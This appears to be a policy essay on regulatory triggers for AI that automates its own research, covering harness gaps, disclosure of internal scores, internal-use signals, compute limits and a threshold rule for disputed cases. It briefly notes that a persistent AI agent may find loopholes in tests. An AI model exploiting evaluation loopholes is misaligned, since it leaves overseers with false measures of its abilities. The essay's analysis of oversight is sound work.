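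A developer could give testers its best internal harness, or run the testers' tasks in it while they watch. Either would remove the part of the gap caused by the harness. That part seems small on ordinary software tasks, but its size on long research tasks is unknown.

A company could weaken this design by handing over something other than its best harness, such as a product team's tool instead of a research team's prototype. It could also provide the best harness with a small token budget. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, suggests that companies run their AIs with something like 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users. That figure is offhand, but if it is even roughly right, testers who got the harness without the budget would see only part of the performance.

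Testers can make this harder by also running the same tasks in a good public harness. If the company's supposedly best tool does worse, the company should have to explain why. Testers should also choose tasks the company has not seen, since a harness tuned to a known test would produce a high score that is a poor guide to performance on other work.

False alarms should be less common than with a safety margin, because testers measure the performance instead of guessing at it. The main risk is an undetected loophole in the tests, which a more persistent agent is more likely to find.

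#### Compulsory disclosure of the best internal scores

A law could require developers to report their best scores on a fixed set of coding tasks, whatever model, harness and budget produced them. In principle, this would cover every part of the gap, including the part that comes from unreleased models outside testers can't use.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and a report may describe the situation up to 30 days before publication. A model that went into internal use just after one report's cut-off date could therefore go about seven months before a report covers it, long enough for time horizons to grow almost fourfold. A second rule is meant to prevent this by requiring Anthropic to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models it has already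 analysed. Time horizons grow by only about 20% in 30 days, but the period begins when Anthropic makes the determination, so a slow or lenient determination would weaken the rule without breaking it. A legal deadline could instead run from the day a model became available to most employees, the date METR used in its assessment.

Companies can also avoid a high score by not running the test, so a disclosure law would need to require a minimum token budget and a schedule. Even then, a developer's internal score can understate the best result it could get, for example when testing is rushed. Anthropic once finished its evaluations three days late because its teams were still improving their elicitation, then lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed work. It also found that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as choosing the best of several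 attempts, though it thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low.

Relying on developers' summaries is another weakness. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, METR found that the company had counted one missing survey response as a negative one. The survey had 16 respondents, so one answer is over 6% of the sample. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR sent more than two dozen questions about it. Regulators would need the underlying results as well as the reported number, and the right to ask such questions.

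A high score would give a false alarm if the performance it measured did not carry over to real research. Publishing scores can also hurt a company when there is no alarm, because competitors can see how far ahead it is. Reporting them only to the government would avoid most of this harm.

A trigger may also make companies less open. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for revealing a lot that it did not have to, some of it alarming. The company might be less frank in its next report if a statement about a factor of two could set off government action.

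#### Signals from internal use

Developers already track how much of their work AI does. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Mowshowitz cites one extrapolation in which Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027. Measuring AI's share of the work avoids the elicitation problem, because staff use the newest models on real tasks with the company's own tools and budget. The share also rises before research is fully automated, and METR had asked Anthropic in May for more leading indicators like this.

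They measure how AI is used, however, and the link to faster research is loose. Suppose the 26% refers to working time. Even if Claude did its share instantly, the company would be only

1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35

times as fast unless people also sped up on the remaining 74%. To double the overall pace, they would have to do that part about 1.5 times as fast as before. With AI assistance they might well manage it, so the 26% is compatible with a doubling but is not good evidence of one.

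Lines of code are a worse guide. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Anthropic says it does not reward staff for the number of lines they write. A trigger based on lines of code would give companies a reason to discourage staff from writing as many.

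The 26% is even easier to adjust. It comes from ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it depends on how someone defines "leading" a piece of work that a human supervises. A company could keep the number down by having a researcher approve each step. A cheaper model or a new office policy could also cause a false alarm by increasing use without making research faster. These signals are best used to prompt a closer inspection. An auditor who sees the share jump from 1% to 26% in six months has a good reason to ask for the benchmark scores.

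#### Limits on research compute

A government could also limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, or require companies to report it, instead of measuring coding ability. The elicitation gap would then not affect the trigger, because the trigger would not use a test score. This approach depends on whether compute is a good substitute for what the score was meant to measure.

A limit on research compute is an imperfect safeguard. Under the formula Tadepalli used, if AI made researchers ten times as productive while a limit held their compute constant, progress would still be about 3.5 times as fast (10^0.55). To cancel the effect completely, the government would have to cut research compute about 17-fold. These estimates extrapolate a long way from a simple formula. If researchers can't easily replace experiments with more thought, a fixed limit would slow them more than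 the estimates suggest.

Companies could get around the limit by labelling experiments as product training, renting hardware through a partner or using the servers that normally handle customers' requests. Inspectors would need records of what each large job was for. Even without evasion, the limit would weaken over time, because better algorithms get more out of the same hardware.

A false alarm does the most harm with a compute limit, which affects every company above it, including those whose models are nowhere near automating research. The limit would also slow safety research that needs large experiments. Requiring companies to report a sudden shift of compute from products to research would do much less harm, and a government could use the reports to decide when to use one of the other designs.

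#### A rule for disputed cases

None of these designs would have settled the August dispute by itself. Anthropic and METR had nearly the same number, and it was close to the line. A trigger also needs to specify how likely a crossing must be before the alarm goes off. If p is the probability that the models have crossed, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed one, sounding the alarm has the lower expected cost when

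p > F / (F + M)

If missing a crossing would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, the alarm should go off when the probability of a crossing reaches 10%. It is hard to estimate how bad each error would be, but a government can at least pick the percentage before the company has a result to defend.

Someone also has to set p when the company and its reviewer disagree. Anthropic's policy gives the final decision to two of its own executives, although Anthropic writes in the same document that it would probably be best for third parties to judge developers' safety arguments. If an outside body had been in charge and had applied a 10% rule, the word "plausible" in the private report would probably have been enough to raise the alarm in August.
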